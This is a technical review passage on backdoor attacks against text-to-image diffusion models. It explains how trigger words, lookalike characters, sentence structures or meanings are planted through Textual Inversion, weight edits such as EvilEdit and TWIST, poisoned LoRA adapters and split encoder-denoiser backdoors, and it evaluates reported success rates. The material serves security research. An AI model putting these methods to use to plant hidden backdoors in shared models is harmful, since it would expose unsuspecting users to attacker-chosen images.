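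The success rates come from CLIP, which classified each picture as either the class named in the prompt or the class of the target. When the prompt named a car and the target was a particular dog, the attack counted as a success if the picture looked more like a dog than a car, even if it showed a different dog. Huang and colleagues present the ability to target one particular object as a main advantage of their attack, but these success rates don't measure it.

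They also compare their 99.3 percent success rate with 69.4 percent for BadT2I. The BadT2I figure is exactly the average of the success rates Zhai and colleagues reported for their two object swaps, so it seems to come from a test with different objects and a different judge.

### New words or existing ones?

Huang and colleagues used sample pictures to compare several kinds of trigger for Textual Inversion. When they taught the model "[V]" alone as the name of a particular drinks can, "[V] car" produced a car with a texture similar to the can's, which could give the backdoor away. Two-part triggers such as "[V] dog" and "beautiful car" avoided this problem because neither part worked without the other. The researchers consider pairs of existing words the stealthiest choice because the prompt then contains no strange characters.

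They also varied how many of the training pictures showed the target. The set always had six pictures. Some showed the dog, and the rest were ordinary pictures of the object named in the trigger:

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
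| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

This shows how the attack performs when examples contradict each other. It gives little evidence about the smallest number of pictures the attack needs, and it doesn't test the claim that a single picture can be enough, because one dog picture always came with five that contradicted it.

When a model uses a published tokeniser, comparing its vocabulary with the original would list every added entry. Huang and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about such models when they suggest that a defender would struggle to find the added entry among tens of thousands. An addition wouldn't prove an attack, though, because legitimate uses of Textual Inversion add entries too.

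### Rewriting the keys and values

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) planted a backdoor without any training images by editing $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. If the trigger gives the same keys and values as the target text, the rest of the denoiser processes both in the same way.

Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $c_{tr}$ the embedding of the trigger and $c_{tar}$ the embedding of the target. The attacker looks for the new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

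$$\lVert W^*c_{tr}-Wc_{tar}\rVert_2^2+\sum_i\lVert W^*c_i-Wc_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term makes the new matrix give the trigger the same output that the old matrix gave the target. The middle term discourages changes to the keys and values of a list of other words, with embeddings $c_i$. For the trigger "beautiful cat", the list contains "beautiful" and "cat". The last term adds up the squared changes to all the matrix entries, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

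Every term is a square, so a formula gives the best matrix directly:

$$W^*=\Big(Wc_{tar}c_{tr}^T+\sum_i Wc_ic_i^T+\lambda W\Big)\Big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^T+\sum_i c_ic_i^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The attacker repeats the calculation for each key and value matrix.

To see why the protected words are needed, leave them out and treat each embedding as a single vector. The formula then simplifies to

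$$W^*=W+\frac{W(c_{tar}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^T}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The new matrix shifts the output for any embedding $x$ towards the target by an amount proportional to $c_{tr}\cdot x$. For example, with the invented values $\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2=9$ and $\lambda=1$, the trigger's output moves 9/10 of the way to the target. If "cat" has an embedding of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "beautiful cat", then $c_{tr}\cdot x=7.2$, and "cat" receives 72 percent of the full shift. An ordinary request for a cat could then set off the backdoor. When Wang, Guo and colleagues left out the protected words, their sample pictures showed that both "cat" and "beautiful flower" could activate the backdoor.

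To change the matrix's output for "beautiful cat" while preserving its output for the very similar "cat", the edit has to change the matrix a lot in the direction where the two inputs differ. This probably explains why a very small $\lambda$, which permits large changes, ruined the model in the paper's tests.

Wang, Guo and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and used the edited model to generate 1,000 pictures for "a photo of a beautiful cat". An image classifier recognised a zebra in all of them. FID rose from 16.16 to 16.29. The edit took one second and covered 19.2 million weights, or 2.2 percent of the U-Net. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5 percent, but the pictures for clean prompts drifted further from those of the original model as the number of backdoors grew.

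When the target is a picture that is hard to describe in words, the attack first uses Textual Inversion to find an embedding that makes the clean model draw something like it, then uses that embedding as $c_{tar}$. The search adds about five minutes.

The semantic attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues changes the same cross-attention layers, but does so through training, with a clean model as the teacher.

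### One layer of the text encoder

*TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits the text encoder instead. The idea comes from research on language models that found factual associations stored in certain layers. Such a layer works somewhat like a lookup table, in that an input vector pointing in a particular direction produces a particular output.

TWIST makes a small change to one layer's weight matrix $E$:

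$$E'=E+uv^T \qquad\text{so that}\qquad E'x=Ex+(v\cdot x)\,u$$

The vector $v$ responds to inputs that resemble the trigger, and the layer then adds the shift $u$. For unrelated words, $v\cdot x$ should be close to zero, so the layer's output barely changes.

The attacker optimises the shift so that the encoder's final embedding of the trigger matches a clean encoder's embedding of the target. The calculation uses the trigger in many sentences, because the surrounding words affect its embedding. A penalty keeps the shift small. This takes 25 seconds and needs no captions or pictures from a training set. The edited matrix has 2.36 million weights, about an eighth as many as EvilEdit changes.

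Li and colleagues tried editing layers 3 to 11 of CLIP's text encoder. Editing the seventh layer worked best, with an average success rate of 91 percent. Edits near the input or output worked much less well.

They then made "dog" produce a cat in five image models:

| Image model | Edited encoder | ASR | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 100% | 23.70 | 24.84 |
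| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 100% | 23.80 | 24.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 98% | 27.36 | 27.88 |
| SDXL | CLIP | 98% | 83.11 | 83.41 |
| FLUX.1 | T5 | 95% | 29.48 | 32.75 |

The FLUX result is the most interesting because the backdoor still worked with T5, a text encoder that, unlike CLIP, was trained on text alone. However, FID rose more than in the other models.

Most of these tests used an ordinary word as the trigger, but Li and colleagues also tried less common triggers. An added asterisk worked in sample pictures, and the letter "ô" worked 95.4 percent of the time.

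Users often load an adapter on top of a model, which can weaken a backdoor edited into the text encoder. Li and colleagues tested ten adapters from the sharing site Civitai. The backdoor's average success rate was 88 percent with five adapters unrelated to its subject, but fell to 64 percent with five adapters about dogs, one of which disabled the backdoor completely.

### Why do the figures for EvilEdit disagree?

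Wang, Guo and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for EvilEdit, and Lyu and colleagues measured 98.3 percent in their own tests. But Li and colleagues measured an average of 12.75 percent. They measured zero percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target.

The tests used different prompts. The two high figures come from a single template, "a photo of a" followed by a phrase such as "beautiful cat" or "cool car", while Li and colleagues used 50 sentence patterns. EvilEdit aligns the embedding that the trigger has when it appears alone. Words placed before the trigger change that embedding, so varied sentences could weaken the attack.

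But this can't be the whole explanation. Wang, Guo and colleagues also tried the single word "cat" in 80 sentence patterns, with a gun as the target, and the resulting pictures fell among the guns when plotted. The edit in Li and colleagues' test may have been too weak, since it changed FID by only 0.06. Settling the question would require running the same edited model on both sets of prompts.

### A backdoor in an adapter

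A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W+BA$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has only 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824, which limits what it can learn.

Lyu and colleagues first trained an adapter with the ordinary loss on a mix of car pictures captioned "car" and pictures of the target captioned "cool car". The backdoor worked only 5.4 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 percent on SDXL. They attribute the low rates to the similarity of the two captions, which makes the two sets of examples push the same few weights in opposite directions.

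Their method, MasqLoRA, puts adapters on both the text encoder and the denoiser. It adds a loss that moves the trigger's embedding away from "car" before the denoiser has to deal with it:

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding and that of the target, such as "cat", and $s_n$ is the trigger's similarity to "car". The loss would reach zero only if the trigger matched "cat" exactly and pointed directly away from "car". Both can't happen, because "cat" and "car" don't point in opposite directions, so training reaches a compromise. If this loss is weighted too heavily, the change spreads to the plain word "car", which starts to produce cats as well.

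MasqLoRA also gives the poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest denoising steps, where the overall layout of a picture takes shape.

With "cool car" as the trigger and a cat, dog or plane as the target, the average success rate was 99.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL. The CLIP score for clean prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 31.42, compared with 32.36 for an adapter without a backdoor.

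MasqLoRA's adapter has 28 million weights and the failed one had 15 million, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the extra size probably doesn't explain the difference, because MasqLoRA's success rate was low when Lyu and colleagues trained it without the added loss.

Adapters for six art styles also carried backdoors. The trigger was "high-quality" in front of the style's name, and the targets were violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures. Success rates ranged from 75 to 88 percent. Many people add words like "high-quality" to their prompts, so they would activate such a backdoor by accident.

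People often load several adapters together. When Lyu and colleagues stacked four of their backdoored adapters, the success rate fell from 99.8 to 91.6 percent for objects and from 81.4 to 65.5 percent for styles. The style adapters' CLIP score on clean prompts also fell, from 30.6 to 23.4. The test combined only backdoored adapters, whereas a real user would more likely combine one with several clean ones.

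### Two halves of a backdoor

Some developers combine a text encoder from one source with a denoiser from another, for example to pair an encoder that handles anime vocabulary with a denoiser that produces a particular style. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor between the two parts in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*.

The altered encoder is trained to keep the embeddings of the user's request in a triggered prompt and replace only the first vector with a fixed marker. In the attack by Struppek and colleagues, the encoder instead turns the triggered prompt into the target text. A clean denoiser should mostly ignore the marker, but the altered denoiser has learned to produce the attacker's picture or style in response to it. The altered denoiser behaves normally with a clean encoder, which never produces the marker.

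CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so its first vector should be the same for every prompt. It is unclear how the altered encoder in this design makes that vector depend on a trigger later in the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues compared outputs with a fixed target picture using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. With a Cyrillic "а" as the trigger, similarity was 0.94 when both the encoder and the denoiser were altered, but 0.11 when the altered denoiser was used with a clean encoder. When the target was Van Gogh's style, the complete backdoor succeeded 94 percent of the time. FID rose from 17.12 to about 18.

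There is less evidence that the altered encoder has no effect when paired with a clean denoiser. Jiang and colleagues show sample images for this combination but don't report a success rate for triggered prompts.

Training used 256 captioned pictures. Preparing the two parts in parallel took 63 minutes, compared with 176 minutes for training a whole model end to end. The attack worked with all nine pairings of the three encoders and three denoisers tested, with similarities between 0.93 and 0.96.

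In another test, GPT-4o judged that 97 percent of the pictures the backdoored model drew for prompts with the word "doctor" showed white doctors. It is hard to say how much of this the backdoor caused, because the paper doesn't give the clean model's percentage.

Splitting the backdoor between the encoder and the denoiser makes it harder to find by testing either part alone, but the attacker reaches fewer people. If one developer in a hundred picked the altered encoder and, independently, one in a hundred picked the altered denoiser, only one in ten thousand would have both. Jiang and colleagues accept this smaller reach because they aim to control who is affected.

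### The methods side by side

The success rates here come from each method's own paper. They use different targets and judges, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What changes | Data needed | Time | Size of the change | Models tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion (Huang and colleagues) | One new vocabulary entry | 4–6 pictures | Minutes | One vector | Stable Diffusion | 99–100% |
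| DreamBooth (Huang and colleagues) | Denoiser | 4–6 pictures | About 2 minutes in later tests | 860 million weights | Stable Diffusion | 44–100% |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices in the denoiser | None | 1 second | 19.2 million weights | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% |
| TWIST | One layer of the text encoder | None | 25 seconds | 2.36 million weights | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL; FLUX.1 | 91% on average |
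| MasqLoRA | Added adapter; base model unchanged | A small set, 30% of it poisoned | – | 28 million added weights (SD 1.5) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | 99.8% for objects |
| Combinational attack | Text encoder and denoiser | 256 pairs | 63 minutes | Weights in both networks | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Waifu Diffusion 1.4 | 94% for a style |

A small change to the weights can still require distributing a large file. Someone who edits 2 million weights has to share the whole text encoder, whereas an adapter is a separate file.

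### Has anyone found one in circulation?

None of the studies discussed here reports finding a backdoored image model or adapter in public use. Researchers planted the backdoors in these studies for experiments, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated how several attackers' backdoors accumulate in one shared model. Detection research also relies on such attacks. For example, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tests its method on EvilEdit and MasqLoRA.

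The closest thing to a real case is a classifier for toxic comments, which reads text and produces no images. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeng and others that identified the model, shared on Hugging Face, as very likely to contain a backdoor, which falls short of a confirmed attack. The model had more than 33,000 downloads in a month.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none. If Lyu and colleagues are right that sharing sites generally don't check adapters for backdoors, a working one could circulate for some time before anyone recognised it. But thousands of users would see the effects of a backdoor triggered by "dog" or "high-quality", so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against backdoors with such common triggers than against those triggered by a rare character.

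## How far does success depend on the wording of the prompt?

People retype prompts, correct the spelling, add words and rephrase them. Whether a trigger still works after such a change depends on what has to stay the same. The table orders triggers from those that require a single exact character to those that require only a meaning, which many sentences can share.

| Trigger | What must stay the same | Changes that keep the trigger | Changes that lose it |
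|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "о" or zero-width space | One character code | Rewriting the rest of the prompt | Retyping the prompt by hand |
| "[V]" | A short string of characters | Rewriting the rest of the prompt | Leaving out a bracket |
| "I love diffusion" | Three words in order, and in one version their place at the start | Changing everything after the phrase | Dropping one of the words |
| "president" with "writing" | Two words, anywhere in the prompt | Changing the words around them | Probably, using a synonym for either |
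| A sentence structure | The order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | Using different nouns and verbs | Adding an article |
| A cat chasing a butterfly in a yard | Subject, action, object and scene | Using synonyms, or changing active to passive | Usually, leaving out or replacing one of the four |

### Exact characters and rare strings

A Cyrillic "о" works as a trigger in almost any sentence, because Struppek and colleagues trained their encoder on varied captions with the letter inside many different words. A user can change the subject, style or word order, or copy and paste the prompt, without removing the trigger. Retyping the prompt on an English keyboard removes it, as does a spelling correction that replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "o".

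The zero-width space that Zhai and colleagues used is invisible, so anyone who retypes the prompt will unknowingly leave it out. Software that strips invisible characters will also remove it.

Neither character is likely to appear by accident in an English prompt. But someone who writes prompts in Russian uses the Cyrillic "о" in nearly every sentence and would presumably trigger the backdoor repeatedly.

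People can type a rare trigger string such as "[V]", so it stays intact if they copy it exactly when retyping a prompt. CLIP ignores capitalization, but a missing bracket changes the tokens.

A backdoor planted with Textual Inversion can require exact wording even when its trigger is an ordinary phrase, because the tokeniser uses the added vocabulary entry only when the spelling matches. In an example from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), the prompt "beautiful car" produces a Chow Chow, but the misspelling "beautful car" produces a car. Some defences reword prompts for this reason.

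### Parts of a common phrase

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether everyday words could work as a trigger when the attack trains the denoiser and adds nothing to the vocabulary. Their trigger was "I love diffusion", a phrase of four common tokens, and the target was a patch in the generated image. At first they trained on captions containing the phrase, paired with pictures containing the patch. The patch then also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the phrase's words.

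This is probably because the four tokens always appeared together in the altered captions, so each of them predicted the patch as well as the whole phrase did. Hardly any other caption would have paired "diffusion" with an unpatched picture, so the denoiser could lower its loss by reacting to any of the words.

They fixed this by changing the captions in the regularisation term. Some now began with part of the phrase, and others contained the whole phrase somewhere other than the start. They trained the denoiser to treat both kinds as ordinary prompts, after which the patch appeared only when the prompt began with the complete phrase.

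The start of the prompt is a convenient place for a four-token trigger phrase. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the phrase has the same four vectors in every prompt that begins with it. If the phrase comes later, its vectors change with the words before it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the trigger's position matters. They took a model with a patch backdoor and trained it further on ordinary pictures, adding the trigger to some of the captions. When they put the trigger at random positions, the backdoor weakened gradually. When they put it at the start, where the attack had put it, the backdoor disappeared soon after this further training began.

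The stricter version of "I love diffusion" is easy to break by accident, because a user who copies the prompt and adds "A photo of" at the front moves the phrase and disables the trigger. The evidence for both versions is sample pictures with a patch as the target, so we don't know how often part of the phrase activated the first version or how reliably it failed to activate the second.

Naseh and colleagues' word pairs are less sensitive to position. "President" and "writing" can appear anywhere in the prompt, with any words between them, so the pair is easier to keep when rewording a prompt. With "professor" and "cinematic", one word alone was often enough to trigger the backdoor.

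### How the rest of the prompt competes with the trigger

Even when the trigger survives, the denoiser also receives vectors for the other words in the prompt. These can help or hinder the attack, depending on the target.

The trigger in Zhai and colleagues' backdoor turns a dog named elsewhere in the prompt into a cat. They selected their training captions by the words "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats", and report that the word "puppy" never appeared in this training. The model still drew a kitten for "puppy", so they conclude that the backdoor works on meaning and has not just linked one word to another.

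This is probably because CLIP gives "puppy" and "dog" similar embeddings. The change that the denoiser learned for "dog" would then carry over to "puppy", while whatever marks the animal as young would remain and make the cat a kitten. The zero-width space has to match exactly, but the word for the dog can vary. This is only one example, and testing prompts with "poodle", "hound" or "man's best friend" would show how far the effect extends.

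*BlackMirror* tests something similar by removing objects from a triggered prompt while keeping the trigger. The attacker's change usually persists. If the attack swaps one object for another, the rest of the picture still varies widely with the wording, but if the target is one fixed picture, the images stay almost the same whatever the other words are.

Struppek and colleagues' target prompt attack is meant to remove the influence of the other words in the prompt, but for some prompts they had to replace more than one letter to remove every trace of the original request. They found that traces were particularly likely to remain when the trigger was in extra keywords added to the prompt.

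This may be partly because training replaced every "o" in a caption, so a prompt with only one replaced letter contains a weaker trigger. The position of the letter probably matters as well. If "A boat on a lake, oil painting" has a Cyrillic letter only in "oil", the vectors for "A boat on a lake" come before the trigger and are the same as they would be without it. The attacker can't train the encoder to change them without also changing the vectors for clean prompts that begin with the same words, which the utility loss penalises. The denoiser therefore receives unchanged vectors for "A boat on a lake", followed by vectors that have moved towards the target.

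If the Cyrillic letter is in "boat" instead, only the start marker and the first "A" come before it. Every later vector can change.

The target usually overrides the rest of the prompt even when the trigger comes late, possibly because of padding. Stable Diffusion pads short prompts to a fixed length, normally 77 tokens. The padding comes after the trigger, so its vectors can also carry the target, and in a short prompt they far outnumber the vectors for the words. Researchers could test this explanation by moving a Cyrillic trigger letter from word to word in the same sentence and recording how much of the original request remains.

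### A sentence structure as the trigger

A trigger doesn't have to contain any particular word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used a sentence structure. (The later version of the paper has the title *Trigger without Trace*.) Their main trigger is this sequence:

determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun

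A determiner is a word such as "the", "a" or "my". "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly" and "My phone on the table buzzed after message" both fit the sequence, but they share only the words "the" and "after", so no list of suspicious words would catch both.

Zhang and colleagues chose the structure because, among those that still gave readable sentences, it was the rarest in a large collection of real users' prompts. They then trained the text encoder to give any sentence with this structure the embedding of a target description, much as in the homoglyph attack. CLIP's encoder combines information from several words, so it can in principle learn to recognise a pattern that cannot be detected from any single token.

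The researchers tested four targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight, using 100 sentences per target that were not used in training. The attack succeeded 97.5 percent of the time on average, and more than 94 percent of the time with each template length they tried. Longer templates did more harm to results on clean prompts, perhaps because training tied more unrelated words to the target.

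Unlike a fixed phrase, this trigger remains when someone replaces all the nouns and verbs, but changing the order of the parts of speech should remove it. "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" should therefore not contain the trigger, even though it means almost the same as the first example.

The training set also included near misses, which Zhang and colleagues made by swapping, adding or deleting words in the triggered sentences. The encoder had to treat these as clean prompts, and it did so in the sample pictures. When the researchers left the near misses out of training, the success rate rose to 100 percent, but sentences that no longer fitted the structure could also activate the backdoor. They don't give a rate for these accidental activations, which would be the most direct measure of how well the encoder had learned the structure.

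The template ends with a noun that has no article, which is natural in "Every child at the beach plays with sand" but odd in "A rabbit in the yard darts toward burrow". Most people would write "toward its burrow", and the extra word would break the template. The encoder might partly have learned to recognise the missing article instead of the whole structure. Sentences that lack the article but differ from the template in every other way would test this. The paper is also inconsistent about the article. It gives "His dog in the yard barked at the man" as an example that follows the structure, although that sentence has one word too many, and elsewhere prints it without the second "the".

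Zhang and colleagues also tested much heavier rewording, replacing letters with lookalikes, then words with synonyms, then making random changes. The syntactic backdoor still worked 35.5 percent of the time, compared with zero for the homoglyph attack. Synonyms are usually the same part of speech as the words they replace, so they can leave the sentence structure intact. The edits also badly damaged clean prompts, lowering their CLIP score from 23.41 to 13.27. Ordinary rewording changes the words less but often changes the structure more, so the 35.5 percent figure is a poor guide to how often the trigger would work after people rephrase a prompt themselves.

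Chen, Jiang and colleagues later tested the attack and measured a much lower success rate of 66.2 percent. Their backdoored model also handled clean prompts badly, with an FID of 48.70 compared with 24.49 for the unaltered model. In the original experiments, FID rose by less than two points. The two teams evidently produced quite different encoders, so the lower success rate may reflect a poor reproduction more than a weakness of syntactic triggers.

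### A meaning as the trigger

Chen, Jiang and colleagues define their semantic trigger by its subject, action, object and scene. In their main example, a cat (subject) chases (action) a butterfly (object) in a yard (scene). The target is an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars.

One attack used 11 wordings of the trigger, such as "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly", and trained the key and value matrices to treat all of them like the target text. With only a few wordings, the success rate was low or unstable, so the model needed a range of examples to learn which differences in wording didn't matter.

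For the test, GPT-5 wrote 100 new sentences with a similar meaning. All of them activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five combinations of trigger and target, the average success rate was 99.94 percent on that model and 99.63 percent on SDXL. The published examples are all plain sentences, though. Many people write prompts as long lists of keywords about lighting, cameras and artists, which could weaken the trigger's effect.

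The paper also offers a mathematical argument for why paraphrases should work. Suppose the embeddings of two prompts, $T(y)$ and $T(y')$, are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. For a key or value matrix $W$,

$$\lVert W\,T(y)-W\,T(y')\rVert_F \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The inequality means that similar embeddings produce similar keys and values.

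The inequality holds for any matrix, including those in a clean model, so it can't explain by itself why a paraphrase activates the backdoor and a near miss doesn't, and the experiments are better evidence. If the embeddings of a paraphrase and a near miss are equally close to the original trigger, the bound is the same for both. To separate two very similar prompts, the edited matrix also has to amplify small differences, which requires a large $\lVert W\rVert_F$ and so weakens the bound.

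Training also included fragments of the trigger sentences, for which the altered matrices had to produce the same keys and values as the clean ones. Chen, Jiang and colleagues then measured how often incomplete or slightly different descriptions activated the backdoor, using 100 prompts of each kind:

| Change to the meaning | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
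| No action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | "That kitty quickly pursued the butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three parts missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A related scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
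| An unrelated scene | People watching a kite at the beach | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model learned most of the combination, but the butterfly seems to be the most important part, since the backdoor rarely or never activated without it. On SDXL, prompts with a butterfly in a yard but no cat activated the backdoor more than a third of the time.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues say that prompts less similar to the trigger generally cause fewer accidental activations, but similarity can't be the only factor. All 100 paraphrases activated the backdoor, with CLIP similarities to the trigger ranging from 0.65 to 0.94. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts with one part missing had average similarities of 0.66 to 0.76, also in that range, but mostly didn't activate it. Training must have made activation depend on particular differences in meaning, such as whether the prompt includes a butterfly.

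Both the syntactic and the semantic attack also escape several published detectors more often than most backdoors with fixed triggers do.

STEBA, another attack from 2026, plants backdoors as much as 15.07 times faster and with 82 percent less graphics memory, according to *STEDiff* (Pan et al., 2026). It builds on the paper's finding that only some of the denoising steps matter much for planting a backdoor. STEBA could make any of the slower attacks more practical, but it doesn't introduce a new kind of trigger or change which prompts activate the backdoors.

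### Surviving rewording or avoiding accidents

The semantic attack gives the clearest measurements of what an attacker gains and loses by making a trigger broader. Chen, Jiang and colleagues varied the weight of the loss term that keeps incomplete descriptions clean:

| Weight | Success, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accidental activation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Success, SDXL | Accidental activation, SDXL |
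|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77.8% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 27.9% | 100% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 5.7% |
| 1.0 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 10.0% |

Without this penalty term, the backdoor activated on every paraphrase and on most of the incomplete descriptions. A weight of 0.5 removed most of these accidental activations without lowering the success rate. At higher weights, the backdoor began to miss real paraphrases. On SDXL, accidental activations became more common again at the highest weight, so a heavier penalty doesn't reliably make the trigger more precise.

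The 3.0 and 5.7 percent figures are probably too low. In the earlier table, several kinds of near miss activated the backdoor far more often at the same weight. That table used complete sentences, while these figures seem to come from fragments like those the model had learned to ignore in training.

Even a modest activation rate for incomplete triggers can matter, because they may be much more common in prompts than the full trigger. Imagine a million prompts in which, to use invented counts, 10 describe a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard and 1,000 describe the chase without mentioning a yard. At the 17.8 percent rate for a missing scene on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 178 of the 1,000 would produce the astronaut, so nearly all activations would come from prompts without the complete trigger.

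A rare character avoids this problem because it is unrelated to what the user wants to see. For the same reason, it is lost when someone describes the same picture in their own words. A trigger can survive rewording only if it is part of what the user is requesting. If the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, for example, anyone who asks for that picture can activate the backdoor without knowing it exists.

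## How far does success depend on the conditioning architecture?

Researchers designed most of the attacks described so far for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. These models have one text encoder, so an attacker who alters it controls everything the denoiser receives about the prompt. Newer models have two or more, so if an attacker alters only one, the others still encode the user's prompt faithfully, and the image depends on how the denoiser combines the conflicting encodings.

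### How the prompt enters the denoiser

| Image model | Text encoders | Source of per-token embeddings | Source of pooled embedding | Route into the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP-L | CLIP-L | – | Cross-attention |
| SDXL | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | Both | CLIP-G | Cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | All three | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | Joint attention |
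| FLUX.1 | CLIP-L, T5-XXL | T5-XXL | CLIP-L | Joint attention |

Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders. CLIP-L has 123 million weights, and CLIP-G, a larger version, has 695 million. T5-XXL has about 4.8 billion, or 85 percent of the total.

Per-token embeddings are the sequence of vectors described in the first section, which let different parts of the picture draw on different words.

A pooled embedding is a single vector for the whole prompt, which CLIP makes from the end marker's vector. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the denoiser combines it with the step number and computes two vectors, $a$ and $b$, that rescale and shift the activations $x$ inside a layer:

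$$x' = (1+a)\odot x + b$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Every position in the picture gets the same $a$ and $b$, so the pooled embedding seems better suited to setting an overall style or subject than to placing an object.

SDXL joins the two CLIP vectors for each token end to end. When the denoiser multiplies the joined vector by a key matrix, each encoder's part meets its own block of the matrix, and the results add up:

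$$K = W_K\begin{bmatrix}c_L\\ c_G\end{bmatrix} = W_K^{L}\,c_L + W_K^{G}\,c_G$$

If an attacker poisons only CLIP-G, changing $c_G$ by $\Delta$, the keys change by $W_K^{G}\Delta$ while CLIP-L's contribution stays the same. The denoiser therefore receives a mixture that ordinary prompts wouldn't produce. A perfect match to the target embedding guarantees the target picture when the model has a single encoder, but when it has several, the attacker must alter all of them to get the same guarantee.

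Stable Diffusion 3 also joins the two CLIP vectors, then adds T5's vectors to the sequence as extra tokens. Its joint attention combines text tokens and image positions in one sequence, where each can attend to all the others. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer, whereas in cross-attention every layer receives the same ones.

The conditioning architecture matters for EvilEdit because the attack calculates new key and value matrices from the trigger's embedding. In a U-Net, the attacker knows that embedding in advance for every cross-attention layer. In a joint-attention model, the text vectors have already mixed with image information after the first layer, so the formula would need to change.

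The trigger's position may matter less with T5 than with CLIP, because T5's encoder passes information in both directions. A trigger in T5 can therefore change the vectors of the words before it, which isn't possible in CLIP.

### Poisoning Stable Diffusion 3 one encoder at a time

Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested how many encoders an attacker needs to poison. They used the teacher-student losses from Struppek and colleagues to train a poisoned copy of each of Stable Diffusion 3's three encoders separately, without the denoiser. They then combined poisoned and clean encoders in all seven ways that include at least one poisoned encoder.

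The trigger was a Cyrillic "о", and the team tested four kinds of target. Five targets were fixed scenes, such as a white teapot. Another five replaced a dog with a cat, a bird, sunglasses, a cup or a banana. Four were styles, and three replaced "pointing" with holding, touching or kissing. For each kind, the team looked for the set of encoders with the fewest weights that they could poison and still match the results of poisoning all three.

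| Target | Smallest effective set | ASR with that set | ASR with all three | ASR with adapters on the smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 77% |

Poisoning both CLIP encoders replaced the whole scene 70 percent of the time, and poisoning T5 as well raised this to about 98 percent. Poisoning CLIP-L alone never worked as well as poisoning all three encoders, although it gives an attacker complete control in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where CLIP-L is the only encoder.

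"Smallest" means the fewest weights to train. T5 is so large that any set of encoders containing it is larger than every set made up only of CLIP encoders. The results therefore show that an attacker can do without T5 for three of the four targets, though T5 may still influence them.

### Why do the targets need different encoders?

Chen and colleagues relate the differences to how much of the picture's meaning the attack has to change. This fits the whole-scene result, since a clean T5 encoder still gives the denoiser a full description of what the user asked for, and the poisoned CLIP encoders have to override all of it. A style conflicts less with T5's embedding because the original prompt usually doesn't specify one.

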